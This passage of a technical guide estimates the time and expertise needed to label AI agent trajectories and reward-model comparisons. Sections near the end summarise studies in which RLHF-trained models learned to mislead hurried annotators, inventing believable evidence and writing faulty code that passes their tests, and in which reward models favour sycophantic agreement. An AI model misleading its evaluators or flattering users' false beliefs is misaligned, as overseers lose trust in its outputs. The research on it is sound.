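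In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set out to record every error, not only the decisive one. Their four annotators went through 148 trajectories step by step, noted each error's type, evidence and severity, and scored the whole attempt on four scales. They found 841 errors, nearly six per trajectory. Annotating a GAIA trajectory took 30 minutes, and annotating one from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, took 40. Researchers then checked each trajectory's labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, which raised the total to about 110 person-minutes for GAIA and 120 for SWE-bench.

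In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) average these totals to 115 minutes. Assuming $20 an hour, they estimate a cost of $38 per trajectory, and about $9.20 for each of the 184 failed trajectories. Since four-fifths of the TRAIL trajectories came from GAIA, the true average is nearer 112 minutes. Checking accounts for 80 of those minutes, so a project that needs only one annotator's opinion should start from an estimate of 30 to 40 minutes.

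Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, tried to shorten the task by having AI models flag suspected errors. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, decided only whether each suspicion was right. They still needed about 20 minutes for each customer-support trajectory and 30 for each data-science coding trajectory. They didn't search for errors the models had missed, which would have taken longer.

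| What the annotator judges | Label | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clips of 1–2 seconds | Preference | 3–5 seconds | Christiano and colleagues |
| Two clips of a driving game | Preference | 7 seconds | Kazantzidis and colleagues |
| Two 150-word answers | Preference | 75 seconds | Calculated, reading only |
| Two legal documents | Preference | 1.9 minutes (median) | Yang and colleagues |
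| One legal document | Rubric score | 4.7 minutes (median) | Yang and colleagues |
| Screen recording, median 121 steps | Success or failure | 15 minutes | Lù and colleagues |
| Computer-use trajectory, up to 100 steps | Success or failure, with details | At most 16 minutes per annotator | Sun and colleagues |
| Customer-support trajectory | Check of flagged errors | 20 minutes | Pisupati and colleagues |
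| Data-science coding trajectory | Check of flagged errors | 30 minutes | Pisupati and colleagues |
| Failed trajectory of several agents | Decisive error | 27 person-minutes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Research or bug-fixing trajectory | All errors | 30–40 minutes; 110–120 with checking | Deshpande and colleagues |
| Professional work product | Preference | Over 1 hour | Patwardhan and colleagues |
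| Summary of a 100,000-word book | Preference | 7 hours | Calculated, reading the book only |

Judging work can take longer than doing it. A SWE-bench bug takes an experienced engineer about an hour to fix, as Pisupati and colleagues point out, but labelling an agent's attempt at one takes two hours with checking. The GDPval tasks, by contrast, take a professional seven hours on average, and a comparison takes about an hour. The GDPval experts looked at a finished product, while the TRAIL annotators looked at every step that led to one. If only the quality of the product matters and an annotator can see it, judging the trajectory as well wastes money.

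### A reading-time estimate for long trajectories

For trajectories longer than anyone has timed, a planner can estimate the judging time from the number of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of a word in English. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed trajectories of search agents, which answer hard questions by looking things up on the web over many steps. The trajectories average 65,100 tokens.

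65,100 × 0.75 ≈ 48,800 words

48,800 ÷ 240 ≈ 203 minutes

Reading one trajectory takes almost three and a half hours, and comparing two of that length takes nearly seven. Reading the whole collection once would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

Reading times vary widely around the average. The median trajectory has 39,400 tokens and takes about two hours to read, while a tenth of trajectories exceed 152,000 tokens and take nearly eight hours or more. The eight agents' average lengths ranged from 24,400 to 118,300 tokens, so the choice of agent alone can change the average reading time almost fivefold.

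Few annotators would read every word, since about 49,100 of the 65,100 tokens are text that the agent's tools returned, much of it from web pages. Skimming that part at double speed cuts the total to just over two hours. Skipping it leaves 50 minutes, but then the annotator has to trust the agent's account of what it read. That is risky with these trajectories, because in about 16% of them the main cause of failure was reliance on a source that the agent hadn't properly checked, and in another 11% the agent attached a fact to the wrong person or thing.

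The timed studies provide a cross-check. The failed trajectories that Zhang, Yin and their colleagues labelled averaged 22 messages and took 27 minutes each. The search trajectories average 73 messages, so at the same pace each would take about an hour and a half. A reasonable planning figure for one reading is therefore between one and a half and three and a half hours.

An annotator can't save much time by stopping at the first serious mistake. Liang and colleagues found that 46% of the critical errors fell in the last third of the trajectory. When the error is that the agent never looked for some piece of evidence, an annotator has to read to the end to be sure of it. The team considered unaided reading too slow and had an AI model suggest where to look first.

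The token count has to be based on what annotators will see on screen, not on the stored file. The raw GAIA files in TRAIL average about 287,000 tokens, which would take 15 hours to read by the same arithmetic, yet the annotators needed half an hour. Such files probably repeat earlier messages at every step and contain technical data that nobody reads.

### What takes time besides reading

Many judgements require work beyond reading the text. A GDPval expert who compares two spreadsheets has to open both, check the formulas behind the totals and compare the inputs with the reference files. The tasks also involve slide decks, design files, audio and video, and an expert can't skim an hour-long recording as they could a page.

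Annotators may have to run code before they can tell whether it works. The Counsel annotators took 50% longer on coding than on customer support, even though they were reviewing only flagged steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 trajectories of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps. If each trajectory took 40 minutes, as a bug-fixing trajectory did in TRAIL, reading them all once would take about 1,200 hours. The researchers decided that purely manual labelling would cost too much.

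Most published times leave out the time it takes to verify facts. When an agent failed to find something on a website, Zhang and colleagues had to visit the site to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Deshpande and colleagues did not check facts outside the trajectory and warn that doing so would add to their estimate. The SearchAuditor annotators were told not to browse the web. Checking ten important claims in a trajectory at three minutes each would add half an hour, which would double the time for many of the trajectories in the table.

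The standard for success also affects how long a judgement takes. Sun and colleagues counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or verified it through the software it was using. Under that rule, an annotator has to find where the agent obtained or verified the answer, as well as compare it with a key.

Tracing a late failure to its origin is the slowest kind of checking. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked the step that caused a failure and the later step where the agent first recognised that something was wrong. Some agents never recognised it, so nothing in the trajectory pointed back to the mistake. The annotator has to pick a step, judge whether the attempt would have succeeded without that mistake, and then look for an earlier candidate. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students did this work, and two people labelling the same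 trajectory placed the cause more than 20 steps apart in 38% of cases.

A reward model that scores whole trajectories can learn from success and failure labels alone. Having annotators also record why a trajectory succeeded or failed is worth paying for only if the training method uses that information or someone plans to fix the agent by hand.

### Segments or whole trajectories

The obvious way to save time is to show annotators less. As with the robot clips of 2017, though, part of the time stays fixed however short the segment is, and for agents that part should be larger. A simple formula is

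time per judgement = a + b × steps

where a is the time to understand the task and the situation, and b is the time per step.

Suppose an annotator takes 15 minutes to judge a 121-step trajectory, including 3 minutes to understand the task and its background. The other 12 minutes come to about 6 seconds per step, so a ten-step segment takes 4 minutes, 3 for the background and 1 for the steps. The annotator can then judge 15 segments in an hour instead of 4 whole trajectories. But each segment takes more than a quarter as long as the whole trajectory and covers only a twelfth of it. Judging every segment of one trajectory separately would take 48 minutes, over three times as long as judging it whole. Segments save money only when the reward model can learn from a few of them, or when one annotator judges several from the same trajectory and spends the 3 minutes on background only once.

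Short segments can also hide what happens earlier or later in a recording. Lù and colleagues describe a recording in which a person asked to make a logo with a triangle drew a pentagon instead, then recoloured and exported it as requested. The drawing is visible at step 38 and the finished logo at step 105, so a segment that contains both needs 68 of the recording's 115 steps. The last thirty steps alone look like competent work. Someone who sees only the drawing and has the instruction can catch the mistake, but can't know whether a later step corrected it.

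Missing context also causes errors in the other direction. The AI models that flagged steps for the Counsel annotators had access only to what came before each step. In one case, a model flagged a reasonable intermediate step as an error, and the human annotator, who could read the rest of the trajectory, rejected the flag. People who judge isolated segments face the same difficulty whenever an agent takes an odd step that proves useful later.

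Labels on whole trajectories lose information too. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of agents that answered a quiz question correctly even though one agent spent eight search cycles on a pointless sub-question, and another reasoned that the man it was checking was a software engineer and then confirmed that he was an actor. A "success" label rewards every step equally. A reward model can learn which steps tend to hurt if it has enough trajectories, but that takes more labels, which have to be weighed against the time saved on each one.

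Segments therefore suit tasks in which a good step looks good immediately, such as a robot moving forward or a polite reply to a customer. For tasks with delayed effects, showing a segment together with the instruction and the final result is a sensible compromise. In the logo example, an annotator with the instruction, the frame from step 38 and the finished picture could give the right verdict in a minute or two. This works only if someone knows which segment to show, and finding it may require reading some trajectories in full first.

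### Comparisons or rubrics

The form of the question also affects the time. Annotators can score each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria, instead of choosing the better of two answers. Yang and colleagues compared the two formats using the same tasks and the same group of lawyers. The 30 tasks came from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey, and each had a rubric written by legal experts. The researchers instructed a language model to write answers at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate) on six qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three or compared all three pairs.

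The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to give a rubric score and 1.92 minutes to make a comparison, and the comparisons also matched the intended levels better. They preferred the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. The gap was wider when the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task and ranked the three levels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order and 0 is no relation, comparisons reached 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. One reason rubrics did worse is that answers from different levels earned the same number of points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

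These results are less favourable to comparisons than they appear. The better answers were nearly always longer, so a judge who picked the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To test the effect of length, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

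A simple model separates the two influences. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, both in percentage points above or below an even split:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting one line from the other gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage of 20.3 points. This estimate is rough because, with only 12 lawyers, the share left for everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%, and because the model assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Not all of the length effect is a mistake, since a fuller legal analysis may deserve to win. But the researchers accept that lawyers may have been quick partly because they used length as a shortcut, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn the same shortcut.

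In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, both by choosing the better answer and by rating each answer separately from 1 to 5. Annotators agreed about equally often in both formats, and the researchers found no evidence that comparisons gave better data. A person's ratings agreed with their own choices only 60% of the time, so the two formats may be measuring somewhat different things.

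The two studies don't contradict each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev used a single overall rating rather than a rubric, and they measured agreement, which can be high even when everyone is wrong. They didn't report how long either format took. Yang and colleagues had a known order to check judgements against, but they constructed it themselves, and it was confounded with length. Comparisons of legal documents are clearly faster, but the evidence that they are also more accurate is weak.

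The time saved by comparing answers instead of scoring them depends on how many answers each task has. Scoring n answers with a rubric takes 4.73n minutes, while comparing every pair takes 1.92 × n(n − 1)/2 minutes. With three answers, scoring takes 14.2 minutes and comparing takes 5.8. The two are about equal at six answers, and at ten, scoring takes 47 minutes and comparing takes 86. A project can avoid this increase by comparing only some of the pairs. The 4.73 minutes also don't include the time experts spend writing and reviewing the rubric, which a project with many different tasks has to repeat.

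A rubric also shows why one answer beat another, so a reviewer can check a disputed score criterion by criterion. A preference label doesn't give a reason unless the annotator also writes a justification, as the GDPval experts did, and that takes time. Comparisons are the better default for training an ordinary reward model on a few answers per task, with answers of similar length in each pair where possible. Rubrics make more sense when a task has many answers or when someone will need to defend the labels.

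### Timing a pilot

Published labelling times vary too much to replace a measurement on the actual task. A project can time its annotators in the same pilot it uses to estimate how many labels it needs, if the labelling software records when an annotator opens and submits each item.

The mean time per judgement is a better basis for a budget than the median, because a few slow judgements account for much of the total. The lawyers in JudgmentBench spent 242 hours in total, but a budget based on the median time for each format would have allowed about 170 hours, which is about 30% too few. The 242 hours exclude 56 records of more than half an hour each. The longest was 54 hours, presumably because the lawyer had left the page open. Some of these long records may reflect real work on a hard item, so it helps to ask annotators about them before deleting them.

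Fifty timed judgements are usually enough for a first estimate. If the standard deviation of the times is about equal to their mean, which is common when most items are quick and a few are slow, the standard error is about 14% of the mean (1/√50). With two hundred judgements, it falls to 7%.

The pilot also needs the right mixture of trajectories. Sun and colleagues found that failed attempts were markedly longer than successful ones, so a pilot made up mostly of successes will underestimate the time for an agent that still fails often, as most do early in training. The team can correct for this by recording each item's length along with its time, then estimating a and b in the formula above and recalculating the cost when trajectory lengths change.

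## Deciding what expertise annotators need

Some comparisons need a chemist or an experienced programmer to label them correctly, while others need only a careful reader. Specialists cost more per hour and are harder to find, so it makes sense to use them only where their labels would differ from other people's.

### Knowledge, time and instructions

An annotator can give a wrong label because they don't know the subject, lack the time or tools to check the answer, or misunderstand what the task's designer wants. The remedies differ greatly in cost. Hiring a specialist raises the hourly rate, giving annotators more time adds to the cost of every label, and writing clearer instructions costs the same however many labels are collected.

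Annotators can make mistakes because they lack time, even when they seem to lack expertise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words) and would take almost 16 minutes to read. The people who wrote the answer key had no time limit. Most of the annotators were teachers, writers, editors or students, and better-educated ones would still have had time to read only a fifth of the passage.

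Misunderstood instructions can spoil labels even from people who know the subject well. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked students to read sentences from German restaurant reviews and mark which aspects, such as food or price, each sentence expressed an opinion about. Two students misunderstood and labelled every aspect, marking those the sentence didn't mention as neutral. Agreement was about 51 and 52 out of 100 in two of the five batches, compared with 82 to 85 in the others. The students didn't need to know more about restaurants. The researchers added a warning to the interface before the next group started.

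Expert annotators also need good instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, recruited experts in general topics, mathematics and 30 academic subjects. It revised their instructions over several pilots, and the share of answers on which all the experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

### Why missing knowledge pushes labels in one direction

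Annotators who can't judge the substance of the answers they compare usually go by what they can see, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with what they already believe. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. Different annotators tend to make these mistakes in the same direction, so adding more annotators of the same kind doesn't cancel the mistakes out.

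When annotators can't judge which answer is correct, a reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry can learn to reward whatever else sways their choices. If they can't tell which of two medical answers is right and choose the more confident one 60% of the time, the reward gap that best fits their labels is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the confident answer. Random choices would produce a gap of zero. Collecting ten times as many labels from these annotators would only estimate the 0.41 more precisely.

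Training then amplifies the annotators' mild preference for confident, wrong answers. In the usual form of RLHF, the model maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If all answers of one type earn the same reward, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of one type over another by exp(strength × reward gap), where strength measures how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. With a gap of 0.41, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of strength. A model that starts out giving the confident, wrong type of answer 30% of the time would give it 76% of the time at a strength of 5 and 96% at a strength of 10.

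Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for sycophancy, here meaning endorsing a user's false belief. They considered pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices exactly and labels are unlimited, the reward model favours agreement on average whenever the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are above zero. Light optimisation against that reward model then makes the language model more sycophantic.

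A reward model that averages log-odds can favour corrections even when they lose most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, an unusually clear refutation, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction. Annotators who can recognise a decisive refutation may therefore offset a larger number of mild preferences for the wrong answer.

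The team also measured how common the problem is in public reward models. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models scored the endorsing answers higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

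These measurements don't show whether the bias arises because annotators share the user's misconception or because they know better and still prefer the answer that feels supportive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers. They haven't tested this, but having someone else label the answers costs little.

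### Reliability that depends on the question

Few annotators are good or bad at everything. A programmer may judge database code well and graphics code poorly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, described this by adding a reliability term, β, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(A, B) × (R(A) − R(B)))]

The usual formula sets β to 1 for every annotator. With a reward gap of 1, raising β from 1 to 3 increases the chance of the right choice from 73% to 95%. If β is 0, the annotator is guessing. Here β depends on the two clips as well as the annotator, so the same person can be reliable in one region of the state space and nearly useless in another.

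In their experiments, each annotator's reliability has a bell shape:

β(A, B) = a × exp(−‖b([g(A), g(B)] − c)‖²)

The function g reduces a clip to one or a few numbers, c is the centre of the annotator's field, b sets how narrow the field is, and a is the highest reliability. Suppose g is a robot's speed and a and b are both 1. One annotator's field is centred on a speed of 0 and another's on a speed of 2. When both clips show a speed of 0, the first annotator has a β of 1 and chooses correctly 73% of the time. When both clips show a speed of 1, both annotators have a β of 0.14 and are right about 53% of the time. When one clip shows a speed of 0 and the other a speed of 2, each annotator knows only one of the clips, so both have a β of 0.02 and are right about 50% of the time. Choosing the best annotator for each pair is therefore not always enough, because some pairs lie outside every annotator's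 field.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns from preferences, and four synthetic annotators with different fields of expertise. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot walk. They compared asking a random annotator with always asking the one whose β was highest for the pair. They also varied how they chose pairs, using pairs on which several reward models disagreed, pairs of similar clips, or a mixture of the two. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

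| Annotator | Pairs | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Mixture | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert annotator more than tripled the walker's reward, a difference of almost seven standard errors. The cartpole result is less certain because, although the reward nearly doubled, the runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. Similar clips are more likely to fall within one annotator's field, but using them alone lowered the reward on cartpole, perhaps because the reward model could learn little from many of the pairs.

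The gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The program used every annotator's true β for every pair, which nobody knows for real annotators, and both tasks are small.

The model also leaves out the most harmful kind of error. In these experiments β is never negative, so an annotator outside their field is right at least half the time. But an annotator who always trusts the more confident answer will be wrong more than half the time on questions where that answer is usually false, and asking them those questions does more damage than asking nobody.

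### Choosing between skill and price

Choosing an annotator involves price as well as expertise. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes price in a model called the Hidden Utility Bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options without knowing what each is worth. In this version, the agent also doesn't see the value of what it receives. At each step, it can take an option or pay an annotator to compare two outcomes. The annotators all share the same values, but each has a fixed β and a price.

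One example is a program that recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5, and theory papers 1, but the program isn't given these values. At one conference, 80% of the papers are on applications and 20% on theory, for an average value of 6.6. At another, 20% are on applications and 80% on benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice. The program therefore has to learn how much more the student values application papers, not only that the student prefers them.

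An almost perfect judge can't show how much better one paper is than another. A professor with a β of 50 will prefer the application paper every time, whether it is worth 1 point more or 3. An annotator with a β of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so the frequency of their mistakes shows the size of the gap. Freedman and colleagues conclude that the noisier annotator is sometimes more informative. But the noisy professor in their example has a β of 0.01 and would choose the application paper 50.25% of the time in the first case and 50.75% in the second. It would take about 10,000 answers for that difference to equal one standard error. Moderately noisy annotators can help measure a gap, but nearly random ones need to give too many answers to be worth paying for at almost any price.

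The Active Teacher Selection algorithm maintains estimates of the values and simulates the consequences of each choice before deciding whether to ask an annotator and which one. Across 20 versions of the conference problem, it earned more on average than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When its annotator was chosen at random, it usually failed to find the best conference.

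A second example, in which the annotators are COVID-19 tests instead of people, shows the trade-off between price and skill more clearly. A symptom survey costs $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory PCR test $62. Their β values correspond to accuracies of about 59%, 79% and 93%. By the inverse-square rule used for the contests between actions, 23 surveys costing $28 in total carry about as much information as one PCR test, provided their errors are independent. But an infected patient with no symptoms will pass the survey all 23 times. Similarly, buying several cheap labels from non-experts in place of one expensive expert label corrects for slips of attention, but not for mistakes that everyone without the knowledge will make.

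The algorithm needs a β for each annotator, and Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it. Each annotator judges the same pair many times, and the designer already knows which item is better. If an annotator picks the better item with probability p, the estimate of β is ln(p/(1 − p)). An annotator who is right 80% of the time has an estimated β of 1.39, compared with 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which is a typical error of about 0.25. This is accurate enough to identify someone who is guessing, but not to rank two good annotators. Because people remember pairs they have already seen, a real project would have to use many pairs of similar difficulty.

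### Experts and non-experts on the same questions

The best-known measurement of how a lack of subject knowledge affects accuracy comes from GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that were written to be hard to answer with a web search. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the subject got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could use the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

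The experts and non-experts chose from four options, while a comparison offers two. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the non-experts' 34% accuracy would mean they knew about 12% of the answers. They would then choose the right one of two answers about 56% of the time, and the experts 77 to 83%. This overestimates the non-experts' accuracy, because a language model's wrong answer is often more convincing than a random option. Half an hour of extra time helped the non-experts very little. GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset, can't be used to measure the gap, because it includes only questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong.

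In 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on that subset, and later models have done far better. Non-experts are now often less accurate than the systems they judge. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models outperform non-expert annotators in many cases, so only the highest-quality labels still improve them.

Wen and colleagues studied what happens when a model is trained to win approval from people who can't check its work. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither model became noticeably more correct, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose sharply.

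| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The annotators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them slightly more. On the passages, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests of their own, and the model had learned to write faulty programs that passed them. One such program passed every test an annotator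 wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that much of the effect may come from the setup. They report that the reward model never received the passage, and that the language model received so little of it that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

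They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the part with human annotators. The original experiment is therefore still good evidence that hurried people accept well-argued errors, but weak evidence that normal training produces such errors at that rate. The experiment also shows how a project can waste expert labels. If a specialist decides by consulting a document the reward model doesn't receive, the reward model can learn only the style of the answers the specialist preferred.

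More recent comparisons of annotators suggest that expertise matters more when labels are harder to give. Donhauser and colleagues had crowdworkers, students and an expert label 1,000 sentences about restaurants, then trained several models on each group's labels. When annotators only had to choose an aspect and a sentiment, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 85.6 with the crowdworkers' labels, 85.7 with the students' and 86.4 with the expert's. When they also had to mark the exact words that referred to the aspect, the scores were 65.5, 69.3 and 71.5. Two smaller models gained 9 and 13 points when trained on the expert's labels instead of the crowdworkers'.

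Everyone in that study knew about restaurants, so the expert's advantage was knowing the labelling rules. The expert was a PhD student who had helped check the original dataset and was now revising its labels, while the others started from scratch. More training for the crowdworkers would probably have closed some of the gap.

Specialists judging emotional support see differences that other people miss. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts identified some replies to a troubled person as dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the same reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% depends partly on how many crowdworkers read each reply, since one mistaken reader is enough. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), agreement on three qualities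 of supportive replies was between 0.08 and 0.27 among lay annotators and between 0.40 and 0.80 among experts, although the researchers used different statistics for the two groups.

Even among experts, depth of knowledge matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared researchers who knew the general area of an AI-written report with researchers who knew its literature in detail. When shown an AI judge's differing answer and the reasons for it, both groups kept their own answer 15 to 17% of the time. Those with general knowledge were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, while those with detailed knowledge usually treated the difference as a matter of opinion. The AI judge also agreed more closely with the researchers who had only general knowledge, so high agreement with an AI judge is a poor reason to conclude that cheaper annotators are good enough.

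Expert labels can also be biased or disputed. Document length swayed the lawyers in JudgmentBench, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts' disagreements on subjective questions often reflect real differences of interpretation rather than mistakes. Hiring specialists won't produce a single correct label for questions that have no agreed answer in their field.

### What specialist labels add to a reward model

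*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest public collection of this kind, contains 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers from more than 6,400 annotators. About 54% of the comparisons required a specialist. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for 13 languages other than English. They could search the web but couldn't use language models, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Because the project combined web search with specialist knowledge, its results can't show which helped more.

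The team trained separate reward models on different parts of the collection and tested them on RM-Bench, which measures how well reward models distinguish correct answers from subtly wrong ones.

| Labels used for training | Number | Mathematics | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 77.1 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 78.4 |
| Code | 8,857 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 73.5 |
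| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 82.4 |

The science labels did as well as the general labels on mathematics and better on code, with about a quarter as many labels. This fits the idea that each specialist label is more useful, but doesn't prove it, because the questions also differed. Nobody without a degree labelled the science questions, so we can't tell how much the degree mattered.

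The software engineers' labels did worse on code than the scientists' did. The researchers suggest that the cause is the instructions, which told the engineers to reward helpful comments and good style as well as correctness, while the test counts only correctness. The engineers may have been excellent judges by those criteria. A designer who wants working code above all has to say so in the instructions, or the project will pay specialist prices for labels that also reward other qualities.

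### When general judgement is enough

Many preference labels don't require expertise. The contractors in the 2017 experiments needed almost no training, and people can judge which of two replies is ruder without any qualifications. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers report on their annotators, classifies simple preference judgements on everyday content as requiring no specialised knowledge.

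For such work, a screening test can replace credentials. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, gave 50 candidates ten pairs with an obvious winner, required at least nine right answers, and recruited 16 people. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing. But a test made of obvious pairs only checks whether people are paying attention, not whether they would notice a subtle error in a tax calculation.

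Judging is also usually easier than producing. People who can't do a backflip can recognise a good one, and the experts in GDPval compared finished work much faster than a professional could have produced it. But the non-experts who took the GPQA test only had to recognise the right answer among four, and they still mostly failed. Annotators who compare answers don't need the skill to produce them, but when a good answer and a bad one look alike, they still need the knowledge to tell them apart.

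The strongest reason to use fewer specialists is that a reward model's training in one subject can improve its judgements in another. In the HelpSteer3 experiments, training on science labels helped with code. Labels in languages other than English gave the best overall score, largely because the reward model trained on them was less biased towards long answers. When the wrong answer was long and the right one short, it chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the reward model trained on all the English labels. Training on a mathematics forum also helped the reward model in other subjects. A project may therefore not need a specialist for every topic it covers.

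But transfer isn't dependable. Combining all the HelpSteer3 labels gave an overall score of 78.5, lower than the 79.9 from the English labels alone or the 82.4 from the labels in other languages. These results also concern what a reward model learns from correct labels, so they don't show that an expert in one field, such as chemistry, can judge work in another, such as contracts.

Where specialists are too scarce, the remaining option is often a language model with tools. Liu and colleagues concluded that this was the only practical way to label mathematics and code beyond their annotators' expertise, short of paying for expensive experts. They also found that language models gave better labels when the criteria for judging each pair were written down in advance. Such criteria would also help a human annotator who knows the subject but not the designer's priorities.

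### Using a pilot to decide who labels what

The routing methods above worked with simulated annotators, so a project team has to find out for itself where expertise matters. The simplest way is to have experts and non-experts label the same pilot items independently.

Job titles are a poor basis for choosing experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local students who weren't native speakers scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment site's question about expertise was unclear. A short test on items with known answers would have revealed the problem before the project paid for the labels.

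Suppose a team building a programming assistant collects 400 pilot comparisons, 100 each of four kinds. Two experts and one non-expert label every comparison.

| Kind of comparison | Two experts agree | Non-expert agrees with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and clarity | 74% | 73% |
| Following explicit instructions | 88% | 85% |
| Ordinary bug fixes | 86% | 76% |
| Security | 85% | 62% |

The first column shows how often two experts agree, which is the most agreement we can expect between a non-expert and an expert. With 100 items of each kind, the difference between the columns has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The gaps of 1 and 3 points could easily be chance, so non-experts can label those items. The 23-point gap for security is real. The 10-point gap for bug fixes is doubtful, and another 200 items would show whether it is real.

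The next step is to read the disagreements. The non-expert differed from the expert on 38 security items. If the non-expert chose the more confident answer in 30 of them, the errors aren't random, because chance would give about 19, provided the expert neither favors nor avoids confident answers. Extra labels from similar people would then repeat the error. If the disagreements show no pattern, repeated labels are a possible alternative to specialists.

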